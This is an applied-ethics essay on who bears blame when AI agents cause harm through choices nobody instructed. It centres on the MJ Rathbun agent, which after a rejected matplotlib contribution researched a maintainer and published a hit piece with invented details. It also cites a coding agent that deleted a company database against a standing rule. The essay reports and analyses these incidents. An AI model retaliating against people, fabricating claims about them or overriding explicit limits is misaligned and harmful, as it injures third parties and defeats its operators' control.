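# Moral responsibility for harm caused by choices an AI system made without instructions

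## Unspecified choices by AI systems and the conditions for moral blame

Moral responsibility for the unspecified choices of AI systems is a topic in applied ethics that concerns who deserves blame when an AI system harms someone through a choice nobody told it to make. Such choices are common because people describe tasks briefly and leave the system to work out the rest. They matter most with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run programs, send messages and publish web pages without a person approving each step. Blame might fall on the company that trained the model, whoever put it to work, the person who set the task, the system itself, or several of them together. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases it falls on no one.

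### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human behind every new piece of code who can show that they understand it. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it under the rejected change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reports that the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information about him. He says it attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact.

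In the follow-up *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He also explained that the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. By his own account, he was an unusually well-prepared target. According to his *Forensics and More Fallout*, he already knew when the agent's post appeared that an AI had written it, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger, and he had earlier removed his personal details from data brokers' files. Someone without that preparation could have fared much worse. The agent later posted an apology and went on offering code to other projects.

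Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on a personal computer. In every normal session, OpenClaw gives the agent's language model a text file called SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file to set the agent's tone, opinions, boundaries and bluntness. About a week after the attack, the person running Rathbun came forward anonymously and released the agent's SOUL.md file. Shambaugh reproduced the full file and much of the person's statement in *The Operator Came Forward*.

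The file is short and in plain English. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions are to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AI systems that try to intimidate the agent, call things out, and support free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibits being an asshole and leaking private information, then adds "Everything else is fair game." The file ends with an invitation for the agent to rewrite it as the agent learns who it is. It has no instructions about criticizing named people, researching their lives, or what to do when a maintainer refuses a contribution.

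The file also doesn't tell the agent to check with a human before publishing. OpenClaw's standard version advises the agent to ask before acting externally when in doubt. That advice appears in a copy stored in March 2026 by Docs.rs, a software documentation site, and in a template from OpenClaw stored in July. It is uncertain whether the February version had the line. If it did, nobody has established whether the person or the agent removed it.

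The owner's other instructions were just as loose. The owner told Rathbun to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also to check on a schedule for mentions of its name, respond to them, and blog frequently about its work so that the owner could read the blog instead of getting messages. The owner gave day-to-day guidance in replies of five to ten words. When Rathbun reported a comment on one of its submissions, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

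Much of this account rests on one anonymous person's word. The public record shows the rejected change, the attack, the apology and their timing, but not whether the person ordered the post or read it beforehand. The person's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but they appear in a list of denials and "did not" is evidently meant. No one outside has seen the private messages or confirmed that the agent switched between models from several providers. The agent published a text on its blog that matches the file but lacks its last few lines, which is weak confirmation because the person could also post there. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, the person could not tell when the most combative lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had entered the file. They suspected that the file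 had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the person directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cited 59 hours of unbroken activity, long posts published faster than a human could have researched them, and a prose style quite unlike the person's own. As evidence against it, he noted that logs were missing and that the person could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, judged in a short commentary also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial. Shambaugh's estimate is careful, but he was the victim of the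 attack. Still, no better reconstruction has appeared. The case is philosophically hard only if the person's account is roughly true, because few would doubt that they were to blame if they had ordered the attack.

### Gap-filling choices

A gap-filling choice is one an AI system makes on a point that no instruction, rule or setting decided. The system's default is what it tends to do on such a point.

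Rathbun's attack involved several choices, and its instructions covered only some of them. The agent had been told to blog about its work and to respond to comments without asking, so it was following instructions when it published a reply on the blog without review. The harm came from the choices no one had specified: to target the person who refused its contribution, to look into his life, and to present guesses about his motives as findings.

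A permission as wide as "respond how you want" allows any response but, like giving no instruction, leaves the system to choose one. The two may still differ when it comes to blame, because someone who hands a decision over at least knows that there is a decision to make.

People easily mistake other kinds of failure for gap-filling, such as breaking an explicit rule. In 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS despite a standing rule against destructive commands. Somebody had already decided the matter, and the agent went against that decision. Rathbun's case is harder to classify, because the line "Don't be an asshole" in its file arguably forbids a personal attack. If so, the person running the agent had ruled the attack out, if crudely, and the case looks more like disobedience. But the rule leaves almost everything to the judgment of whoever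 applies it, and the lines around it praise bluntness and pushing back. Only the agent was there to decide whether publicly denouncing a maintainer was principled pushback or plain nastiness. Gap-filling therefore fits the file better, though the rule shows that whoever wrote it had thought about bad manners.

A system can also fail at a task whose standard is clear. In the same affair, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken, then admitted that AI had fabricated them. Nobody needs to specify that a quotation should contain the speaker's words, so the tool made an error rather than a poor choice on a matter left open. Blame in such cases depends on quality control and whether anyone checked the output.

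Obeying a harmful order raises a different moral problem. Shambaugh gave a 20% probability to the scenario in which a human told the agent to write the attack or saw it coming and approved. In that case, the agent would have chosen the words, but a human would have decided to attack, and the ordinary ethics of giving orders would cover most of the case. The same text, published by the same agent about the same man, can therefore raise three different moral problems depending on what someone told the agent beforehand, which is why the missing message logs matter so much.

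An AI system's choice can be outrageous by standards that everyone shares even when no instructions covered it. Employers rarely tell new staff not to defame strangers, but an employee who defamed someone could hardly use the lack of instructions as an excuse. Calling a choice "gap-filling" means only that the people around the system had not decided the matter.

### Why instructions run out

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, explained in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) why writing better instructions cannot fully avoid this problem. They drew on a branch of economics that studies contracts between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it.

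A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts cover only a small part of these situations. Twenty circumstances that may each hold or not hold already combine into 2²⁰ situations, a little over a million. Economists say the parties leave gaps because they cannot foresee everything, and because drafting a clause for a remote possibility costs more than the clause is worth. There are also matters that a court could not verify afterwards, so writing them down would achieve nothing.

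Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observed that designers of AI systems are in the position of the principal. They focused mainly on the reward function, the numerical score designers use to train a system to prefer some outcomes over others. Designers choose a score that ranks outcomes correctly in the situations they have thought about, but it may rank them in ways nobody wanted in other situations. Instructions in ordinary English have the same weakness and usually cover fewer situations.

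Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated this with an example from earlier safety research. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention it. Workers interpret their contracts in light of law, custom and common expectations. These supply what lawyers call implied terms, which are duties that bind the parties although nobody wrote them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that human contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps because people know how to fill them, and that AI researchers should try to build systems that can do the same.

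The Rathbun case fits the theory in that the gap in the agent's instructions was unavoidable. No one setting up a bug-fixing agent would think to include a clause about a maintainer who declines a speed improvement under a humans-only policy. But the case also strains the theory, because the robot in the example had no information about vases, while the language models of 2026 had been trained on a great deal of text about how people should treat each other. Shambaugh maintained that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write personal attacks like this one when someone asks on their own websites. If he is right, models of that generation could have followed an implied term against such attacks, and it is unclear why this one did not.

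Incomplete instructions are also a weaker excuse than they first seem, because someone chose who would fill the gaps, even if the gaps themselves were nobody's fault. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that, since no contract covers every case, much depends on who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A person who cannot foresee every case can still arrange to decide the unforeseen ones. OpenClaw's template does this with a one-sentence instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" leaves those decisions to the agent.

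### Developer, operator and user

Three human roles recur in these cases. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and so shapes its defaults. The operator is the person or organisation that configures the model, gives it tools and permissions, and offers or runs it. The user is the person who gives the system a task. When a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model, the model company is the developer, the bank is the operator and the customer asking a question is the user.

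The anonymous person behind Rathbun was both its operator and its user. They were the operator because they installed OpenClaw, gave the agent its accounts and website, and ran it under that personality file. They were the user because they told it to fix scientific software. This simplifies the case in one way, since the operator and user cannot blame each other. It also means that one person may be at fault both for making a vague request and for arranging tools and permissions carelessly.

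The developers are harder to identify. The operator reported switching among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the language model as unknown. It names OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers of the system, a loose use of the term because neither is known to have trained the model that wrote the post. OpenClaw's makers supplied the template that Rathbun's file apparently grew from, including the invitation to rewrite it, and Moltbook may have supplied some of the reading material that changed it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence an outcome that it becomes difficult to assign it to any of them. The operator deliberately made this problem worse by switching models.

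### Control, knowledge and tracing

Contributing to a harm is not enough to deserve blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a deliberately generous test of causation from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that test, the models, the template, the personality file and the operator's curt replies are all plausible causes of the attack. Shambaugh's decision to close the request is also a plausible cause, since there would otherwise have been nothing to retaliate against, but it would be unreasonable to blame him for the attack. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for moral responsibility but far from sufficient, and they warn that people who overlook the difference tend to scapegoat whichever human was closest to the machine.

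Most accounts of moral blame require control and knowledge in addition to causation. These two requirements go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance.

The control condition requires that a person had enough control over what happened for blame to be fair. If the statement is true, Rathbun's operator played no part in choosing the wording or even the subject of the post, but could at any time have asked to see drafts, taken away the blog or switched the agent off. The operator therefore lacked control if the condition requires control over the harmful act itself, but had plenty if control over the activity that produced the act is enough. Much of the disagreement about AI and blame is about which kind of control the condition requires.

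The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. A commenter on Hacker News quoted the operator as having thought that, at worst, maintainers would close a request and block the account. That suggests the operator did not foresee the attack, but it is debatable whether they should have. They had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine to keep their own data from leaking, so they had considered some risks to themselves. But Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an agent had tried to shame a maintainer into accepting code, and it is hard to fault someone for failing to predict the first one. The answer depends largely on how specifically one describes the harm. Few people could have predicted a researched attack on a named volunteer, but it was much easier to guess that an unsupervised agent with this file would sooner or later offend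 someone in public.

Tracing applies both conditions to an earlier point in time, basing blame for a later harm on a choice the person did control. The standard example is the drunk driver, who can't steer properly at the moment of the crash but could have decided not to drink before driving. Rathbun's operator never saw the post and so could not correct it, but they had chosen not to see it and made that choice again each time they told the agent not to ask.

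The philosopher Manuel Vargas identified a problem with tracing in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). An earlier choice can make someone blameworthy for a later harm only if they could reasonably have foreseen the harm when they made the choice, and in many everyday cases people could not. The dangers of drunk driving are well known, but in February 2026 there was no similar history of harm from running an autonomous agent with a swaggering personality file. There is now, so the same conduct would be harder to excuse in a later operator.

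Blame also depends on which earlier choice the harm is traced to. Shambaugh distinguished two versions of the autonomous scenario. In one, the operator wrote the combative lines, and the attack followed from a configuration whose dangers a reader could see. In the other, the agent added lines to its own file over time, and the operator's fault was leaving a self-editing agent alone without reading its changes. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two, and that the exact degree of autonomy hardly alters the danger to the public. It makes a considerable difference to blame, however, because writing a provocation is more blameworthy than failing to notice one.

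Blaming the operator for what happened next does not require tracing. Porter and colleagues analyse responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence, and the attack's publication and its staying online were separate occurrences. Once the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator had every reason to look and full power to act. By their own account, they only replied "you should act more professional". The agent ran for another six days. A reader who does not blame the operator for the attack can still blame them for failing to act during that time.

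Where someone suffers harm, blame seems called for, and no one meets the conditions even by tracing, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

### Attributability, answerability, accountability and liability

Calling someone responsible can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about an AI case sometimes have different meanings in mind. Porter and colleagues adopt the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. In 2011, the philosopher David Shoemaker argued for adding answerability as a third.

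In this sense, an act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values or judgment. If Rathbun's operator wrote the instruction not to stand down, some of the post's belligerence is attributable to the operator. If Rathbun picked up the line from other agents on Moltbook, we can infer little from the post about the operator's values, except that supervision was a low priority. The post could also be attributable to the developers, whose training shaped how the model interprets such a line, or to the system itself, if a system can have values.

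Someone is answerable when others may demand reasons and an explanation from them. Many people demanded these from Rathbun's operator, who said on the central point that they did not know why the agent had written the post. That may be an honest answer about the agent, but it does not explain the operator's own decisions. Shambaugh records no explanation for the longest-lasting of these, which was to leave the agent running after the attack. So a person can be answerable in connection with an act that is not attributable to them, because they owe reasons for the part they did play.

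A person is accountable if they are a fitting target of blame, sanctions, or a demand to repair the harm. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's gesture toward accountability, an apology "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh, who had already described the harm at length. Anonymity protected the operator from most sanctions, but it has no bearing on what the operator deserved.

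Liability, the legal duty to pay or suffer punishment, follows different rules from moral blame. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a publication from a professional body for insurance actuaries, states that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes what they do to their owners. It cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who reason that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility passes to the people or companies they act for. An employer can be liable in this way without being morally to blame, as when it pays for a wrong by an employee it chose and supervised with care. It is also possible to be blameworthy without being liable. Defamation, for example, generally requires a false statement of fact, and people on Hacker News disputed whether Rathbun's post contained one or only insulting opinions.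 Any liability in this case would probably fall on the operator, whose name nobody has officially confirmed. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh wrote in his first post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice.

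## The view that no one is to blame

Philosophers were arguing that some harms done by machines are nobody's fault two decades before MJ Rathbun published its post. They were writing about learning robots and autonomous weapons, but their reasoning applies at least as well to choices an AI system makes without instructions.

### Matthias and the loss of control

Andreas Matthias gave the argument its standard form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the control and knowledge conditions, and took the knowledge condition to require that a person know the particular facts surrounding their action.

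Ordinary machines satisfy these conditions with the help of an operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. For simple objects, common knowledge can serve as the manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because everyone understands what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

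This arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. Matthias imagined an elevator that keeps adapting to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. The elevator also has no defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

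Matthias then argued that human supervision often cannot restore control, because the machine works too fast or has better information than the supervisor. He also argued that society cannot realistically do without such machines. He needed this premise because otherwise people might be at fault for deciding to use them. He concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly blamed.

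Unlike Matthias's elevator, the language model inside an agent usually stays fixed while the agent works. But the agent can take in new text, keep notes and, in Rathbun's case, rewrite its own personality file, so its behaviour can drift away from anything its developer tested.

In another respect, a gap-filling choice is a better example than the elevator. Somebody had at least given the elevator the goal of keeping waiting times short, which it did badly for one passenger, whereas nobody had given Rathbun any goal concerning Scott Shambaugh's reputation. The manual, so to speak, didn't cover this, so no one could have accepted responsibility by accepting the manual. If the operator's account is true, no human chose the attack or could have predicted that particular attack.

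### Sparrow's elimination of the candidates

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers each possible culprit in turn. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that justify it.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

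Blaming the commanding officer seems more plausible, but Sparrow argued that this fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it. He thought the officer might be responsible if the weapon were merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, having accepted that risk.

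The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow held that an agent can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move other people to sympathy or remorse. He did not believe machines would ever meet this standard. They would therefore be in the same position as child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

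Matthias and Sparrow drew opposite practical lessons from the responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that respect for an enemy requires that someone be responsible for each death, so armies should not deploy autonomous weapons. Matthias thought that people would keep using learning machines anyway and that morality and law would have to adjust.

### Retribution, explanation and prevention

People can want to blame someone even when nobody deserves blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, and that many legal philosophers think they are right to. He expected that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots and the companies behind them, though neither will usually deserve it. The robots lack the necessary moral capacities, and the companies will seldom have acted with intention,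 recklessness or gross negligence, which Danaher took to be the standard for retributive blame. Insurance funds or strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, could compensate the victims but would not provide anyone who deserves punishment.

Danaher's claim is narrower than Matthias's, because Danaher held that ordinary negligence does not justify retribution. A careless operator could deserve some blame for an AI agent's choice without deserving the punishment the victim wants.

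Retribution is also only one of the things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separated four problems that the single word "responsibility" had run together:

- A culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame.
- A moral accountability gap, which is a gap in answerability in the sense used here, arises when people cannot explain their own decisions. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
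- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get such explanations from public bodies. Private contractors to some US states, for example, were unable or unwilling to explain failures in software that allocated welfare benefits.
- An active responsibility gap concerns duties before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagined a technology manager who sincerely believes that limiting a product's bad effects is not part of the job.

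When an AI system makes choices that its instructions didn't cover, a lack of active responsibility can produce what looks like a culpability gap. People who never regard a decision as theirs take no precautions over it, and then truthfully say they did not foresee the result. But if they had a duty to think about the decision, failing to do so is a reason to blame them.

Danaher (2022) later defended some responsibility gaps as worth having. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns decisions that sacrifice something morally important whichever option is chosen, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, sets out his three ways of coping: people can deny that the choice is tragic, make it and carry the burden, or delegate it. Delegating to a machine has the advantage that the machine feels no anguish,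 but people are fully relieved of the burden only if nobody then blames them for the machine's decision.

This defence covers few of the choices that AI systems make without instructions. It applies when people recognise a tragic choice and deliberately hand it to an AI system. Rathbun's operator had apparently not noticed that there was a choice to make, and the choice was not tragic, because leaving Shambaugh alone would have wronged no one.

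### Agency without a mind

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines whose choices are in some sense their own. He left open whether any existing weapon made such choices and treated the weapons of 2007 as similar to artillery. Anyone who extends his argument to an AI agent therefore has to explain how the agent's choices differ from where a stray shell lands.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued in 2025 that AI is a new form of agency rather than a new form of intelligence. On this account, a system can act on its surroundings and adapt to them without consciousness, understanding or intentions. If he is right, an AI agent has enough agency for its actions to come between a human's actions and a harm, but it has none of the mental life that blame seems to require.

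*Responsibility Gaps* reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich built a similar idea into his definition of a responsibility gap. On his definition, a gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Requiring a minimal agent excludes floods and landslides, for which nobody expects to blame anyone. Rathbun's attack plausibly involved a minimal agent, and a human blogger who wrote the same post would have been responsible for it. The remaining question is whether anyone was in fact responsible for the attack.

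In *The Start Button Problem*, Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) doubts that machines act at all, arguing that they do nothing until a human starts them. This is a weak reason to blame the human, because starting a process does not make someone responsible for everything that follows.

### Foreseeing the act or the kind of harm

In that example, a person presses a button and a factory full of robots builds a car without further help. One day the robots find that a part is missing. Where a simpler program would stop, they alter the design, make a substitute out of other parts and finish the car. Calderonio suggests that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. Suppose also that the substitute part snaps on the road and injures the driver.

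If blame requires someone to have foreseen the particular act, nobody is to blame for the injury. No one at the factory expected the robots to replace that part in that way, and the engineers who built them could not have listed every way the robots might improvise. Matthias understood foresight this way. In a footnote, he rejected the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, writing that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

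Suppose instead that it is enough to foresee the kind of harm. The factory's owner knew that parts sometimes go missing, that the robots carry on when they do, and that untested components can break. The owner should therefore have taken a precaution, such as having the robots stop or having someone inspect every car that departed from the design. If the owner took none, they are to blame for the injury, even though they could not have guessed which part would fail.

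The second reading is much more plausible, because the first would excuse nearly all negligence. Drunk drivers do not know whom they will hit, and artillery officers do not know where a stray shell will land. Matthias was right that a statistic guarantees nothing about a particular elevator, but people can still act on it. A building manager who knows that a few passengers will wait a very long time can install an override.

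Philosophers had already disagreed about this point in cases that didn't involve machines. In his criticism of tracing, Manuel Vargas described a man called Jeff who as a teenager decides to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays people off very insensitively. The teenager could not have foreseen those layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that the teenager could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat somebody badly, and that this was enough. Whoever wrote the combative lines in Rathbun's personality file was in much the same position as the teenage Jeff.

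Under this reading, any harm becomes foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough, a problem British courts have struggled with. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp fell into an unattended manhole and the explosion badly burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. Both victims were burned by a known source of heat, and the results differed largely because the judges described the danger more specifically in the second case.

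One sensible limit is that the description must be specific enough to show a careful person what to do differently. "The robots may fit a part that breaks" meets this test because it gives a reason for an inspection, while "The robots may do something bad" is too vague. In Rathbun's case, the foreseeable risk of public abuse was a reason to read the agent's posts before they went out. Doing so would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack on Shambaugh, including the features nobody could have predicted.

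### Four denials that the gap exists

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, reaches a similar conclusion through the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but is responsible because they chose to drive knowing that a seizure was possible. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car and the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. Neither knows when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar. The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him, since most people would hold the officer who armed a child responsible for the deaths of civilians the child killed, even though the officer had given up control.

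A defender of the gap can reply that cars and weapons are easy cases because everyone knows roughly what a car can do to people. An agent with a web browser, an email account and a blog can harm people in most of the ways that a person at a computer can, and a list of those ways would be very long. This reply is compatible with the chapter's thesis, which is only that lack of control does not by itself create a gap. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

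The chapter also argues that a gap need not be a moral disaster. Engineers can prevent a repeat by repairing the system, and a funeral can honour a victim even if no one is punished. Sparrow had already argued that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were, which is a reason to find these responses inadequate.

According to Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Himmelreich denies the responsibility gap by arguing that a commander who cannot control a particular harm still controls the risk of it, and can fairly be held responsible on that basis. This is persuasive where the risk was unreasonable. But some risks are reasonable, and a person who takes one with proper care has done nothing wrong even if harm follows. Himmelreich's argument identifies someone who should explain the decision to take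 the risk, but that person does not always deserve blame.

Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he holds that AI systems are not truly autonomous and that the harm they do comes from recklessness or malice among their developers and users. That may well be true of many cases. However, recklessness means disregarding a known risk, and people who leave details out of an instruction often have no particular risk in mind. Any fault of theirs is negligence, which has to be established case by case.

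Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, and his argument depends on the different meanings of responsibility. Even when nobody can fittingly be blamed, someone may still owe the victim an explanation, so responsibility has not disappeared. The best reply, also in *Responsibility Gaps*, is that closing a gap in answerability can still leave a gap in accountability. A victim may welcome an honest explanation from someone who did nothing wrong and still have nobody to blame.

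### Two theories of responsibility

Oimann and Tollon think this debate has made little progress because its participants assume different theories of what responsibility is. They trace the division to the philosopher Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On one theory, facts about a person's capacities, control and knowledge determine whether they are responsible, and blame is correct only if it matches those facts. On the other, the human practice of resenting, blaming and forgiving is more basic, and to be responsible is to be someone for whom those responses are fitting.

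Sparrow, Danaher and Himmelreich write as if the first theory were true. Tigard favours the second, that practices determine responsibility. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who accepted the second theory and also believed in responsibility gaps. This is unsurprising, because someone who accepts it can expect the practices to adapt to new machines.

The diagnosis explains why Sparrow's supporters and Tigard seldom engage with each other, but not why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree, since they share a theory and differ over what a commander has to control. Adopting the second theory also wouldn't settle how much a person must foresee. A community could start blaming operators for every harm their agents do, however careful the operators had been, but its members would still have to ask whether that blame was fitting. To answer, they would presumably want to know what the operator could have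 expected and prevented.

Oimann and Tollon also complain that the debate has relied on two examples, autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and has discussed both in general terms. They recommend examining specific systems, since what a system can do and where people use it may change who is responsible.

### Harms that remain nobody's fault

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing that it is forbidden. The driver is still responsible, because people who drive have a duty to learn the rules. Someone who lets an agent publish and tells it not to ask first has a comparable duty to consider what it might publish. If people can be blamed for ignorance they had a duty to avoid, "it never occurred to me" is often an admission of fault, and someone is to blame in most of the cases where supposedly no one is.

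Perhaps no one is to blame for harms of a kind that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Such harms probably exist, but each kind excuses people only until the first well-known incident. They are also rarer than the novelty of AI suggests. Rathbun's attack may have been the first of its kind, but the precaution against ordinary online abuse would have worked against it too. The operator therefore cannot rely on novelty for a complete excuse, although they arguably deserve less blame than someone who expected an attack this serious.

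Harm can also follow when everyone has been careful. An operator might test an agent, limit its permissions and review its work, and still miss one damaging choice. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to bridge collapses. Bridges occasionally fail without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison assumes the point in dispute, that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. Without such standards, it is hard to prove that an operator was careless and just as hard for the operator to prove the opposite. That leaves uncertainty about who was at fault, but if the operator did take reasonable care, the harm is nobody's fault, whether or not anyone can prove it.

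A third group of cases involves many people who each contribute a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. It might crash in a way that no single participant could have predicted or prevented, but that better coordination would have avoided. Some philosophers respond that responsibility is abundant here, because many people share it. But if each participant acted reasonably, no one is at fault, however many participants there are. If several were slightly careless, someone is to blame, but perhaps less than the harm seems to demand. *Responsibility Gaps* counts that shortfall as a gap too. This kind of gap would be familiar, since a moment's inattention in an ordinary car can kill someone, and the blame the driver deserves may seem far too small for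 the death.

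## The case for blaming the user who gave a vague instruction

If someone is to blame for most of the harms that AI systems cause through choices nobody specified, the person who set the task is an obvious candidate. They wanted something done, decided how much to say about it, and stood to gain from the result.

Suppose a restaurant owner (the user) tells an AI agent provided by a booking company (the operator), "Get us to the top of the local ratings." The agent posts fake complaints about the restaurant across the street, which loses customers. The owner gave the agent no instructions about how to raise the ratings.

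### What a request authorises

People who ask for a result usually authorise the ordinary ways of getting it. Someone who sends a friend to buy milk has agreed to let the friend pick a shop and spend the money, even if neither mentioned it. American agency law, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), takes a similar view. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent's authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the restaurant's agent had annoyed hundreds of past customers by emailing all of them to ask for a review, the owner could hardly disown the emails just because the instruction didn't mention email.

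The restaurant owner did not authorise inventing complaints merely by asking for better ratings, because people do not ordinarily raise ratings that way. But it might be ordinary for an agent. If the owner knew that agents of this type often posted fake reviews, giving one the job would be like hiring a builder known for bribing inspectors. What a request authorises therefore depends partly on what the user knows about the system's defaults.

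The owner also profits from the higher ranking, and it seems unfair to keep the gains from delegating while a neighbour bears the losses. This is a good reason for the owner to compensate the neighbour, but a weak reason to blame them. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle should give it back, even though they have done nothing wrong.

A stronger complaint is that the owner could easily have said more, for example by adding the word "honestly". But no instruction can mention everything, so a user is at fault for leaving out a detail only if they had some reason to mention it.

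Ordinary practice seems to count against the owner. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people typically hold the person operating an unintelligent machine responsible for what it does. But this practice developed around machines whose users know roughly what to expect, like Matthias's candle. Applying it to AI requires limiting it to what users can foresee. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that search for weaknesses in computer systems, borrows a rule with this limit from the law of principals and agents. Under that rule, users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of a system to which they delegate authority, provided nobody has hidden something malicious in the model or the tool.

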